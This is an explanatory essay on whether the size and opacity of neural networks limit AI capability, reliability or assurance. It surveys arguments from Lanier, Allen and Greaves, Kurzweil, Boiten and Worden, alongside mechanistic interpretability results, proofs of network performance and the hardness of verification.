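# Complexity as a limit on AI progress: whether models with billions of parameters are too hard to engineer

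## The claim that complexity will limit AI, and the terms it needs

Most of today's artificial intelligence runs on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has set automatically, sometimes hundreds of billions of them or more. Some computer scientists think nobody can properly engineer such a network, because people cannot understand it and cannot build or check it piece by piece. They expect this to cause problems sooner or later. Before these networks existed, programmers had the same worry about large software, and sceptics of futurism had it about the brain.

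Some writers who claim that complexity will limit AI expect systems to gain abilities far more slowly than enthusiasts hope. Others accept that the abilities will come but expect the systems to stay untrustworthy. These claims are easy to confuse, so it helps to begin with what a model's parameters are and how they get their values.

### Where the numbers come from

Each of the numbers is a parameter, also called a weight, and training is the procedure that sets it. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, implements the procedure in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. It trains a small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. Its training text is a list of about 32,000 first names, and the tokens are the 26 letters plus one marker for where a name starts and ends.

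Every parameter starts as a random number. The program takes one name, say "emma", and works through it one position at a time. At each position, the network turns the letters so far into 27 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. The program takes the probability p that the network gave to the actual next token and computes the loss, −ln p, which measures how bad the prediction was. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without bound as p approaches zero.

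The program then adjusts the parameters itself, so an engineer doesn't have to set them by hand. For each parameter it computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. In Karpathy's warm-up example, L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. L is then 8, and its gradient with respect to a is b + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. The program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next name. After 1,000 rounds, the loss has fallen from about 3.3, the level expected from random guessing among 27 options, to about 2.37, equivalent to random guessing among 11. The network now generates invented names such as "karia" and "vialan".

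In these names a q usually has a u after it, and a network learns this pattern during training. But no line of the program contains a rule about q or u, and nobody put the pattern into any particular parameter.

Karpathy's network has 4,192 parameters, a count that follows from a few settings. The network represents each token as a list of 16 numbers, so its width is 16. Three tables (for tokens, positions and the output) have 27 × 16, 16 × 16 and 27 × 16 parameters, or 1,120 in total. The network's single layer has another 3,072 parameters, in four 16 × 16 grids that let a position draw on earlier positions and two 64 × 16 grids that process each position by itself. In this layout, the number of parameters in a layer is 12 times the square of the width. Karpathy describes large commercial models as more than 10,000 wide and more than 100 layers deep. In the same layout, 100 layers of width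 10,000 would have 12 × 10,000² × 100 parameters, or 120 billion. Scaling the network to that size would take an enormous amount of hardware, but only a change to a couple of settings in the program and no new lines of code.

Karpathy comments at the top of the program file that everything beyond it "is just efficiency". That is true of the algorithm, but it somewhat understates the rest of the work. By his own account, production teams filter and mix trillions of tokens of text, spread training over thousands of processors for months, and tune settings where a mistake can waste millions of dollars. They then train the model further on curated conversations and scored samples of its own answers. Another Karpathy project is a fairer measure of the hand-written code. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes it as a complete ChatGPT-style system, with training code and a web interface, in around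 8,000 lines.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a current open model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are used to process any one token. (MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which a learned switch sends each token through only some of the network.) Reading out all 16 billion at one per second, without a break, would take about five hundred years. The model has two million parameters for each of nanochat's 8,000 lines of code. This ratio gives only a rough sense of how much larger a trained model is than the code that produces it, because the two come from different projects and a line of code is not the same kind of thing as a parameter.

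The Instella team released the weights, training code, training configurations and data recipe, so anyone can try to understand the model, and secrecy isn't what makes it hard. Engineers did a lot of work to choose the network's shape, the loss, the rule for updating parameters and the data, but they did not choose the value of any weight.

### The argument in four premises

No one author sets out the complexity argument in full, but its defenders supply the pieces between them. Assembled, it has four premises:

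1. A trained network has no tractable theory, meaning an account that is short enough to reason with and that predicts the network's behaviour on inputs nobody has tested.
2. Engineers cannot develop, change or test a trained network in parts.
3. Sustained progress in engineering needs either a tractable theory or separable parts.
4. The lack of both gets worse as models grow.

Here, opacity means the lack of a tractable theory, and modularity means a division into parts that people can build, change and test largely separately.

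Either a simple general fact about a system or a division into parts can be enough, because each lets people work without examining everything. *AI and World Models* (Robert Worden, 2026) gives the example of the steam locomotive, a complicated machine that rarely leaves its rails. That one fact lets anyone assessing its safety ignore countless cases, such as what it might do on streets, fields and beaches. Eerke Boiten, professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, explains the benefit of parts in an article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. Conventional software has compositionality, which means that people can understand the whole from the meanings of its parts and the way they join. Once someone has verified a component, other programmers can rely on it without examining its internals, so a team can maintain a program that no single member could understand in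 full.

Both writers say that neither way of managing complexity works for a neural network. Worden says the only full theory of a network is the list of its weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network. Boiten objects that the network has no internal structure that corresponds to what it does, so there are no parts to assign to separate teams or to reuse.

The argument depends most on the premise about sustained progress, which Worden defends least. The premise fits most of the machines Worden lists, from clocks to digital computers, but people have also made good things by trial and error without much idea of why they worked. Worden dismisses the current practice of improving AI models by test and adjustment as "cookery", yet people cooked well long before anyone had a theory of cooking. If trial and error can also take AI a long way, then the opacity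 of networks and their lack of parts do not prevent that progress.

The premise about growth could mean only that a network with ten times the weights takes ten times the work to list, which nobody disputes. The more interesting reading is that a bigger network is also harder to train, steer or predict. That has to be measured, and the result could go either way.

### What a limit could be a limit on

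Suppose the premises hold. The conclusion could still be any of three things.

A capability limit would mean that models stop gaining abilities. Capability here is what a system can do at least some of the time, so a model that solves a problem in one try out of fifty is capable of solving it. A reliability limit would mean that models do not become dependable, however capable they become. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it can do, across repeated runs and varied inputs. An assurance limit would mean that nobody can show that a model is dependable. Assurance is evidence, gathered before use, that a system's failures will be acceptably rare or mild.

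A small trial by Worden illustrates how AI services can have a capability without applying it consistently. He asked several online services to write a program that computes a circle's area from three of the points where it crosses the axes, a and b on the x axis and c on the y axis, and to explain why the answer is right. (The centre lies at x = (a + b)/2 and y = (c² + ab)/2c, and Pythagoras' theorem then gives the radius.) Most services produced correct programs, but some programs were wrong, and some explanations did not match the program they came with. Worden gives no counts and does not name the services, so the evidence is anecdotal.

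A system can also be reliable without anyone having assurance that it is. A lift whose builder left no drawings may run for forty years without a fault, even though its first passenger had no assurance that it would.

The four premises support some of the three conclusions better than others. If a network has no tractable theory and no parts that can be tested separately, it lacks the two usual sources of advance evidence. An assurance limit then nearly follows, and only testing the whole system and putting safeguards around it could avoid that limit. A reliability limit also requires a reason why a system that nobody can vouch for must misbehave. A capability limit requires the strongest form of the premise about sustained progress, which is that people cannot make a network more capable without understanding it or taking it apart.

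### The older versions: software and brains

The writers who came closest to claiming a capability limit were not writing about large neural networks. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000) disputed the idea that ever-faster chips would carry computers past human intelligence by about 2020. He accepted that chips were getting faster but denied that software was keeping up. As evidence, he described a program that had taken about an hour to index his files a decade earlier. On his current laptop, which was better in every dimension, the same job ran overnight, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

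Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave several reasons for this. The work a program has to do often grows faster than the size of the problem. Large programs accumulate old code that new code must stay compatible with. Software also has what he called brittleness, meaning that it breaks before it bends. He cared most about whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because of what software is, but he did not claim to know. He found only "metaphorical support", from biology, for the view that the trouble is intrinsic. If species are a kind of program, then nature has its own software crisis, because evolution has always been slow.

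Lanier therefore posed the claim as a question, though he leaned toward yes. He saw no sign that faster chips would overcome these problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee, but he did not rule out such achievements. His essay also weakens the premise about sustained progress. He remarked that AI had become more of a craft than a science, and that many practitioners had stopped caring how their creations worked. He disliked this, but he conceded that cultures built on craft produce plenty of useful technology, and he based his case for understanding on humanism and the value of reason as much as on results.

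In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves moved the argument from software to brains. Their *Technology Review* essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near", answered the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would dominate biological intelligence. Allen and Greaves called their objection the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observe that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding it gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

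*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, breaks the essay's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain runs into the complexity brake. Copying a brain requires understanding how its parts behave, so it does not avoid the brake. Building from scratch meets the same brake in AI research itself. AI Impacts found the support for this argument unconvincing. Allen and Greaves described the rate of progress in words but did not measure it, and slow progress with far to go does not establish whether human-level AI will arrive before or after a particular year.

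In the lines reproduced on the page *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves suppose that a singularity might one day occur, and say only that it will be a very long time coming. Their claim is about the speed of progress. A slowdown of this kind would delay new capabilities, possibly by a lot, but would not cap them.

### Kurzweil's reply, and how much of it applies to networks

Kurzweil had answered this argument before Allen and Greaves wrote. In *One Half an Argument*, his response to Lanier on the website Edge, he distinguished the brain's plan from its contents. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes. Kurzweil estimates that removing the repetitions leaves 23 million bytes of useful information, less than a copy of Microsoft Word. The brain that grows from it has 100 trillion connections, and describing those connections alone would take a million times more space than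 the genome. The genome therefore cannot list the connections, so it sets up processes that begin with considerable randomness and organise themselves as a person interacts with the world. On this view, researchers need to find only the plan, which is fairly small, rather than program each connection.

He also replied to the biological metaphor, saying that evolution has not been uniformly slow. The first steps took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and the emergence of modern humans hundreds of thousands.

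Kurzweil's figures changed over the years. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he put the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes and called the brain's design about a billion times simpler than the brain. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), his reply to Allen and Greaves, he complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written to answer objections such as the brain being too complicated. The argument depends much less on the exact ratio than on whether a short plan is useful to someone who doesn't yet know how to read it.

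In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers called it bogus to infer from the genome's size that the brain is simpler. He added that Kurzweil had still not explained how anyone would do the reverse engineering, which Myers expected to take long, hard work in physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out that both men accepted that nobody can work out the brain from the genome alone, and that people would have to examine the brain itself.

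This objection does not apply to artificial networks, and Kurzweil's distinction fits them better than it fits brains. Engineers do not need to decipher the plan of a language model, because they wrote it. The plan is the code, such as the 200 lines of microgpt or the 8,000 of nanochat. If a line of code averages 40 characters, nanochat's plan takes up about a third of a megabyte. Willison passes on a rule of thumb from Karpathy that each parameter takes up two bytes on disk, which puts Instella's weights at about 32 gigabytes. The learned content is therefore about a hundred thousand times larger than the plan, a ratio within a factor of ten or so of the one Kurzweil supposed for the brain's wiring.

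This does real damage to the older case for a capability limit. Lanier had argued that somebody would have to write the software for an intelligent machine, and that humans had given no evidence of being able to. Allen and Greaves thought that builders needed a deep understanding first, or else a from-scratch design that research was nowhere near. Training is a way round both demands. People write a short program, supply data, and get abilities that none of them could have written down. (Kurzweil did not quite foresee this either. He expected the main insights to come from studying hundreds of brain regions, and the plan of a language model did not come from brain scans.)

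AI progress could still slow in one way, because researchers have to find better plans for building models, and those may get harder to find. But research in every field runs into diminishing returns, and this has little to do with the number of weights in a network.

Kurzweil's reply is weaker for networks than it looks in two other ways. First, the plan leaves out the training data. Without that data the program produces only random numbers, so a complete account of where the weights came from would include trillions of tokens of text, and would be no shorter to reason with than the weights. Second, and more seriously, you can know how a network was made without being able to predict what it will do next. A short plan supports Kurzweil's point that people could build a mind, but anyone who has to certify the finished network as safe must deal with the 32 gigabytes of weights.

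### Boiten and Worden: the newer version

This is why the recent versions of the argument are so different. Boiten and Worden wrote after models had gained these abilities, and they do not say that progress will stop.

Boiten spent his first twenty years of research in formal methods, which use logic to prove that a program meets its specification. He calls current AI systems "unmanageable" in software engineering terms, for reasons he considers foundational rather than temporary technical shortfalls. He describes a network's behaviour as emergent, meaning that a precise formula governs every artificial neuron, but neither the formulas nor the wiring help much to explain what the whole network does. Emergence in this sense is almost the opposite of compositionality, where the behaviour of the whole can be worked out from its parts. Most of his other complaints follow from this. Engineers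 cannot develop the system in stages, because there are no intermediate descriptions between the goal and the finished weights. Retraining it to fix one error affects other parts of the system and may well introduce another error. Engineers can also test only the entire system, and he regards the evidence from such tests as hopelessly thin.

He forecasts that exponential growth in data and effort will bring modest gains in "impressive plausibility" and "no foundational increase in reliability". The prediction about plausibility is his closest to a claim about capability, and it predicts poor returns, not a ceiling. The rest is a claim that reliability will be limited because assurance is limited. He adds that he would be happy to be wrong, and he does not want the technology thrown away. He sees a role for networks as components where other machinery can catch their errors, in fields like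 weather prediction where nobody expected certainty, and in hybrids with systems that store explicit knowledge.

Worden's paper, a first draft from January 2026, makes a more theoretical argument. He says engineers have always understood their devices much as scientists understand nature, by forming a theory, testing it, and then trusting it for cases they never tried. He argues that a theory can be trusted this way when it is short compared with the amount of data it accounts for. A list of billions of weights can never meet that standard, and he thinks no future engineer or superintelligent analyst could find a shorter theory. He compares a network to a multiplication program that is just a vast table of memorised answers. He thinks further training makes the problem worse, because the theory must then account for that training as well. He concludes that large networks are "intrinsically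 unreliable".

He does not conclude from this that progress will stall. He calls the performance of recent systems surprisingly good, says that AI is progressing rapidly, and warns that what looks impossible today may be feasible tomorrow. He does claim that current systems cannot do certain things, such as get through a game of chess without breaking the rules in the case of a language model, but he blames this on the lack of a stable model of the world, not on the number of weights. His remedy also assumes that networks will stay useful. He would put each one inside a controlling system that engineers build by conventional means and can reason about, so that the whole is safe whatever the network does. Alternatively, he would have an AI write ordinary programs together with proofs of their correctness, and use simple, trusted software to check the proofs.

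None of these writers claims that complexity puts a permanent ceiling on AI capability. Lanier asked whether there might be one, Allen and Greaves predicted a long delay, and Boiten and Worden's arguments are about trust.

Worden moves from a claim about assurance to a claim about reliability without justifying the step. If his reasoning works, it shows that nobody can extrapolate with confidence from a network's test results to its behaviour in use. He concludes that networks are therefore unreliable. But nobody could extrapolate from the undocumented lift either, and it ran perfectly well. On a charitable reading, "reliable" means "something people are entitled to rely on". His conclusion then follows, but it is only an assurance limit. If he means that networks will in fact keep failing, he needs evidence about failures. His evidence is that early language models made things up and the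 latest ones still do. That is true, but it would be true whether the error rate had barely moved or had fallen a hundredfold.

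## Opacity: whether a trained network can have a tractable theory

Worden's argument that no large network can have a tractable theory would also apply to small networks, and researchers have already worked out short theories for a few of those. So the argument can't be right as it stands, though its conclusion might hold for large networks.

### Worden's argument, step by step

Worden argues that tests justify trust in a device only if they support a theory of it. A more complicated theory is less likely to be right before anyone tests it, so it needs more data to support it. He calculates a theory's balance, in bits, by subtracting the information in the theory from the information in the data it accounts for. A theory deserves belief only if its balance is positive. Maxwell's equations have a large positive balance because they are short and account for a vast number of measurements.

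Worden gives the example of a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table, and nobody knows where the table came from. If someone tries 120 products and the program gets them all right, this shows only that it works for those 120, according to Worden. The only theory of the program is the table, which is far too long for the tests to support, and the next product could be wrong. People trust a pocket calculator because it has a short theory, from which someone can prove that it works for every pair of numbers.

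He thinks the list of a network's weights is no better than the table. It consists of statements such as "the connection weight from unit 3478241 to unit 985635 is 0.95423", and the only way to get a prediction from them is to run the network. Nobody can prove that a certain kind of output never occurs, because a tiny change in the input might change the output completely. Passing a test therefore doesn't guarantee how the network will behave on other inputs.

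Most of this follows if the list of weights really is the only theory available. But describing a hopeless theory doesn't rule out a better one. In the multiplier example, Worden stipulates that nobody knows anything else about the table. Even there, a short program could compare every entry with the result of long multiplication, and if they all matched, "it multiplies" would be a good theory of the table. People can also examine real networks, and Worden's paper cites none of the research by those who have.

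### A network with a short theory

That research, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the algorithm a network uses from its weights. In its best-known success, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and if their sum is 113 or more, you subtract 113.

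The dimensions they report imply about 226,000 parameters. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so the network has nearly 18 parameters for every question anyone could ask it. By Worden's standard, the list of weights is a dreadful theory, much longer than a plain list of the answers. Yet the algorithm fits in four steps:

1. Pick a whole number k, called a frequency, and turn each input into an angle on a circle. The input a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and b becomes wb. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
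2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c a score, cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise.
4. Do this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the scores, and choose the c with the highest total.

The sum 100 + 50 is 150, or 37 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 becomes an angle of 140.2° (leaving out full turns) and 50 becomes 70.1°. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3°. The number 37 also has an angle of 210.3°, so its score is 1.

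One frequency isn't enough in practice, because the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. But it scores −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer, 37, gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues have several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. The table that represents the input numbers has significant content at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, and later stages make substantial use of only 5 of them. The final stage turns the activity of 512 internal units into scores for the answers, and it responds almost entirely to ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The activity of 433 of the units roughly follows a simple formula in a single frequency.

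The most convincing tests involved changing the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions significantly worse. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the parts the theory left out had been slightly harming the predictions. Removing the ten patterns from the final stage instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing among 113 answers.

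This theory is tractable, so a network with far more weights than its task needs can still have a theory simpler than the weights themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether understanding a network is useful, because anyone can run this one on all 12,769 sums in a moment, and nobody needed the theory in order to trust it. The analysis also took a lot of manual work for one easy task, and Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models solve much harder problems with more and larger circuits.

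Repeating the work on another network may also give a different result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that other researchers found that networks trained on the same addition task can learn a second algorithm, nicknamed "pizza" (the one above is the "clock"), and that one network can contain several algorithms at once.

There is now a real counterpart to Worden's imaginary multiplier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses had looked for the frequencies that explain addition, found all of them in use with no clear pattern, and suggested that multiplication relies on a less interpretable method. The pattern was unclear because the tool didn't suit the task. A version of frequency analysis suited to multiplication shows a clean pattern, in which the network multiplies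 by adding exponents. For instance, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. A failure to find a short theory is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. The result is also somewhat discouraging, because the right tool for this network came from nineteenth-century mathematics, and there may be no such tool for what a language model does when it writes an apology.

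### Many facts or many interactions

For about the first 1,400 passes through its training data, the adding network memorised the sums it had seen, 30% of the total. Its algorithm for adding formed gradually over the next 8,000 passes, with little visible effect on the sums it hadn't seen. Then weight decay, which keeps shrinking every parameter during training, removed the memorised material, and accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that the memorising and generalising circuits are the only two kinds that matter for the loss on this task.

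After 1,400 passes through its training data, the network was a lot like Worden's multiplier. He would have been right to distrust it, because its success on the sums it had trained on didn't predict its success on others. After 14,000 passes, a short theory could explain how it worked. The number of parameters hadn't changed, so a network's size doesn't determine whether it is opaque.

A system can be big because it contains many separate facts. A telephone directory with a million entries has no description much shorter than itself, but it is easy to understand. You can find the number for any name by reading one line, and a misprint on that line doesn't affect the others. Checking the whole directory takes a long time, but that time grows only in proportion to the directory's length.

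A system can also be big because it contains many mechanisms that affect one another, which makes it harder to understand than the directory, which is only long. If a machine has a hundred on-off switches and each one's effect depends on the rest, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and someone who knows what every switch does by itself may not know what they do together.

Worden's comparison between a multiplication table and a network's list of weights blurs the difference between them. The table works like a directory, so anyone can predict its answer to 6 × 7 by reading one entry, but no one can predict a network's output from a single weight. The table shows that a long theory can be hard to confirm. If networks are hard to explain, the difficulty comes from the interactions between weights.

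A language model holds a great many facts, and no complete theory of it could be shorter than those facts. They make the theory longer but not much harder to use, because it can include statements such as "the model knows the capital of every country, except these four." How the weights of a large model divide between stored facts and interacting mechanisms is an open question, and the division may not be clean. Boiten complains that retraining a network to fix one error can cause another, which suggests that the facts are not stored separately.

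### Turning an explanation into a proof

If people understand a network, they should be able to prove things about it with less work than testing every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with a transformer trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has only 8,320 parameters, by the dimensions they give. They trained 151 copies, which were right 99.92% of the time on average.

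The network gives more weight to larger numbers in its input, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number with the most weight. The proofs use this explanation to different degrees. Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's parameters that produces a percentage, and an argument that the true accuracy is at least that high. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

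The longest proof requires no understanding of how the network works. It runs the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy.

Gross and colleagues give a much shorter proof, which uses the fact that the computation splits into separate paths. This lets them show that if the network is right on certain simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full inputs. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than the longer one, and still guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

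They then used the rest of the explanation, such as the steady rise in weight from smaller numbers to larger ones, to group many cases together. This cut the work by another factor of 16. Although the network's accuracy hadn't changed, the best of these proofs guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy, and some variants guaranteed almost nothing.

The guarantees fell because the explanation is only approximately true. The main pattern in the part of the network that assigns weight is about 620 times stronger than the next one, but a proof must account for the weaker patterns too. Nobody knows how these combine from one step to the next, so Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst case. When they approximated several steps separately, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee was worthless. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable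 reason why such errors don't build up. If so, Worden is also partly right, because a network could have a good short theory of what it is doing without a short proof that it will keep doing it.

Understanding the network still helped. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for copies of the network that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation for accuracy and simplicity. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained meaningful guarantees for modular addition and some related mathematical tasks. The main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

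### What the hardness results imply

Perhaps a computer could do the job instead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the general task, called neural network verification, as a yes-or-no question: given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, does any allowed input lead to an unsafe output? Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units, a very common type of unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

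Building a network out of a logic puzzle shows why. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and a solution makes each letter true or false so that every condition holds. Solving puzzles of this kind is a standard NP-complete problem. In the network, each letter becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The condition above becomes a ReLU unit that computes max(0, 1 − (x_A + x_B + 1 − x_C)), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Each letter also contributes a term x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which can be zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore also quickly solve every puzzle.

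A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour by itself, and researchers usually look for the smallest one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy circuit that has two inputs and six components, most of whose outputs cancel out. One component alone would be enough to produce the same behaviour. But someone who removes components one at a time, keeping the behaviour intact, can get stuck with three, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit, even though the right two could be removed together. To be sure of finding the smallest circuit, you may have to try every combination, and a hundred components have 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

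These results concern the worst case, and AI has progressed despite such results before. A 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest shows that even for a network with two hidden units and one output, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) note in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* that this doesn't make every practical case of training hard, and engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights.

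The comparison is somewhat too optimistic. In training, any good set of weights will do, and small errors are fine. Verification has to deal with the particular weights a network has, and, as with the four-number network, an approximate result may guarantee nothing.

Ordinary software is a better comparison. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This result is stronger than NP-completeness because it rules out slow methods as well as fast ones. People still prove important things about particular programs, largely because they write those programs in ways that make the proofs manageable. The hardness results make it very unlikely that an all-purpose tool could quickly verify any network it is given, but they don't show that any actual language model lacks a tractable theory. A tool that works will have to exploit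 some special structure in the network, which either somebody has to find or training has to put there.

### Attempts on larger models

Recent work by Hadad and colleagues uses existing verification software to find circuits in image-recognition networks. Their method can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full network, within a set tolerance, on every input in a continuous region. Circuits that standard methods found by checking sample inputs could stop agreeing after a very small change to the input. But the networks are standard test cases in verification research and are much simpler than modern language models.

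Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to several real language models. Their main results are for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but they also report results for newer models. The version of GPT-2 they use has about 124 million parameters, roughly 15,000 times as many as the network that picks the largest of four numbers. Researchers often study a language model through stand-ins, simpler networks that imitate one stage of its computation using units that people can label. Ladner and Althoff calculate how far a stand-in can depart from the real computation when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms, but they don't prove anything about what GPT-2 will write.

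For one type of stand-in, the guaranteed limit on the error was small in an early layer, about the size of the changes that the synonyms cause in GPT-2 itself. In later layers it grew so large that the researchers judged that the stand-ins arguably no longer supported a meaningful interpretation. The errors they could actually produce by choosing awkward inputs grew too, so the limit didn't grow only because the software overestimated the possible error.

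They then retrained a stand-in for one of the middle layers to make it easier to verify, which cut the guaranteed upper bound on the error by about 90%. Even so, when they looked at the 20 most active labelled units for a sentence, they could prove for only two or three that the unit would stay among the most active if the wording changed.

These guarantees cover each layer separately, because the software can't yet follow a set of possible inputs through the entire model. Combining them would require showing that small errors in one layer don't grow in the next, a problem Gross and colleagues had already encountered in a network with one layer.

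## Interpretability: how much of a large model can be explained

Ladner and Althoff's proofs were about stand-ins for parts of GPT-2. Researchers use stand-ins because a language model's own units are hard to label. Since 2023, much of the work in mechanistic interpretability has gone into building better stand-ins. The newer ones come with few guarantees, but researchers have applied them to commercial models far larger than the proofs can handle.

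### Why single units mislead

At each stage of its computation, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. Looking for text that makes one of these numbers large often fails to show what the number means. According to *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a network's units, or neurons, are often polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds to several unrelated things.

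The leading explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap. Suppose a network with only two units has to represent three concepts. Texas could be the pattern (1, 0), football (−0.5, 0.87) and French (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these are three arrows from the origin, 120° apart.

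The first unit responds to all three concepts, and a reading of −0.5 could mean football or French, so you have to look at both units to tell which. Even then, a text about both Texas and football produces the sum of their patterns, (0.5, 0.87), which makes each concept look half as strong as it is. Superposition therefore works best when concepts rarely appear together. Most concepts are absent from most text, and a model with thousands of units has room for a huge number of patterns that barely interfere with one another.

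Boiten says that a network has no internal structure corresponding to what it does. That fairly describes what people find when they examine one unit at a time, but the structure could still be spread across the units.

### Pulling the concepts apart

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover the concepts. It turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, f, and then turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

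f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W and D are grids of learned numbers, b and c are lists of them, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for active features, weighted by λ. The penalty makes the list sparse, so that only a few features are active at a time.

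Suppose λ is 0.1 and training on the two-unit network has succeeded, so the rows of W and the columns of D are the three patterns, and b and c are zero. A text about Texas gives x = (1, 0). Multiplying by W gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into f = (1, 0, 0), which means "Texas and nothing else". Multiplying by D gives back (1, 0), so the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is just the penalty of 0.1.

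The list f = (2, 1, 1), or "lots of Texas with some football and French", would also reconstruct x perfectly, because equal amounts of the three patterns cancel out. But its penalty is higher, at 0.4, so training favours the simpler description.

The text about both Texas and football gives f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The concepts are right but at half strength, so the reconstruction x̂ is only half of x. Autoencoders trained on language models also make reconstruction errors, and their features don't describe what is left in the error.

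People or other AI models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Tracing a computation

A list of active features describes one moment in a computation, but not how the model got there or what it does next. A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it predicts the output of one of the model's processing stages from that stage's input, so its features describe a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Researchers substitute the transcoder for the original stages to build a replacement model, which roughly imitates the real one using features that people can label.

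Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* introduces two papers on this method, published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025. One explains the method, and the other, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling at the time.

The main tool is the attribution graph, which covers one prompt and the one token that the model predicts next. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the graph's arrows show how the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error terms (whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce) influence one another and lead to the prediction. Researchers calculate the strength of an arrow between two features by multiplying the first feature's activity by the total weight of the connections between them. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a total connection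 weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to the next feature.

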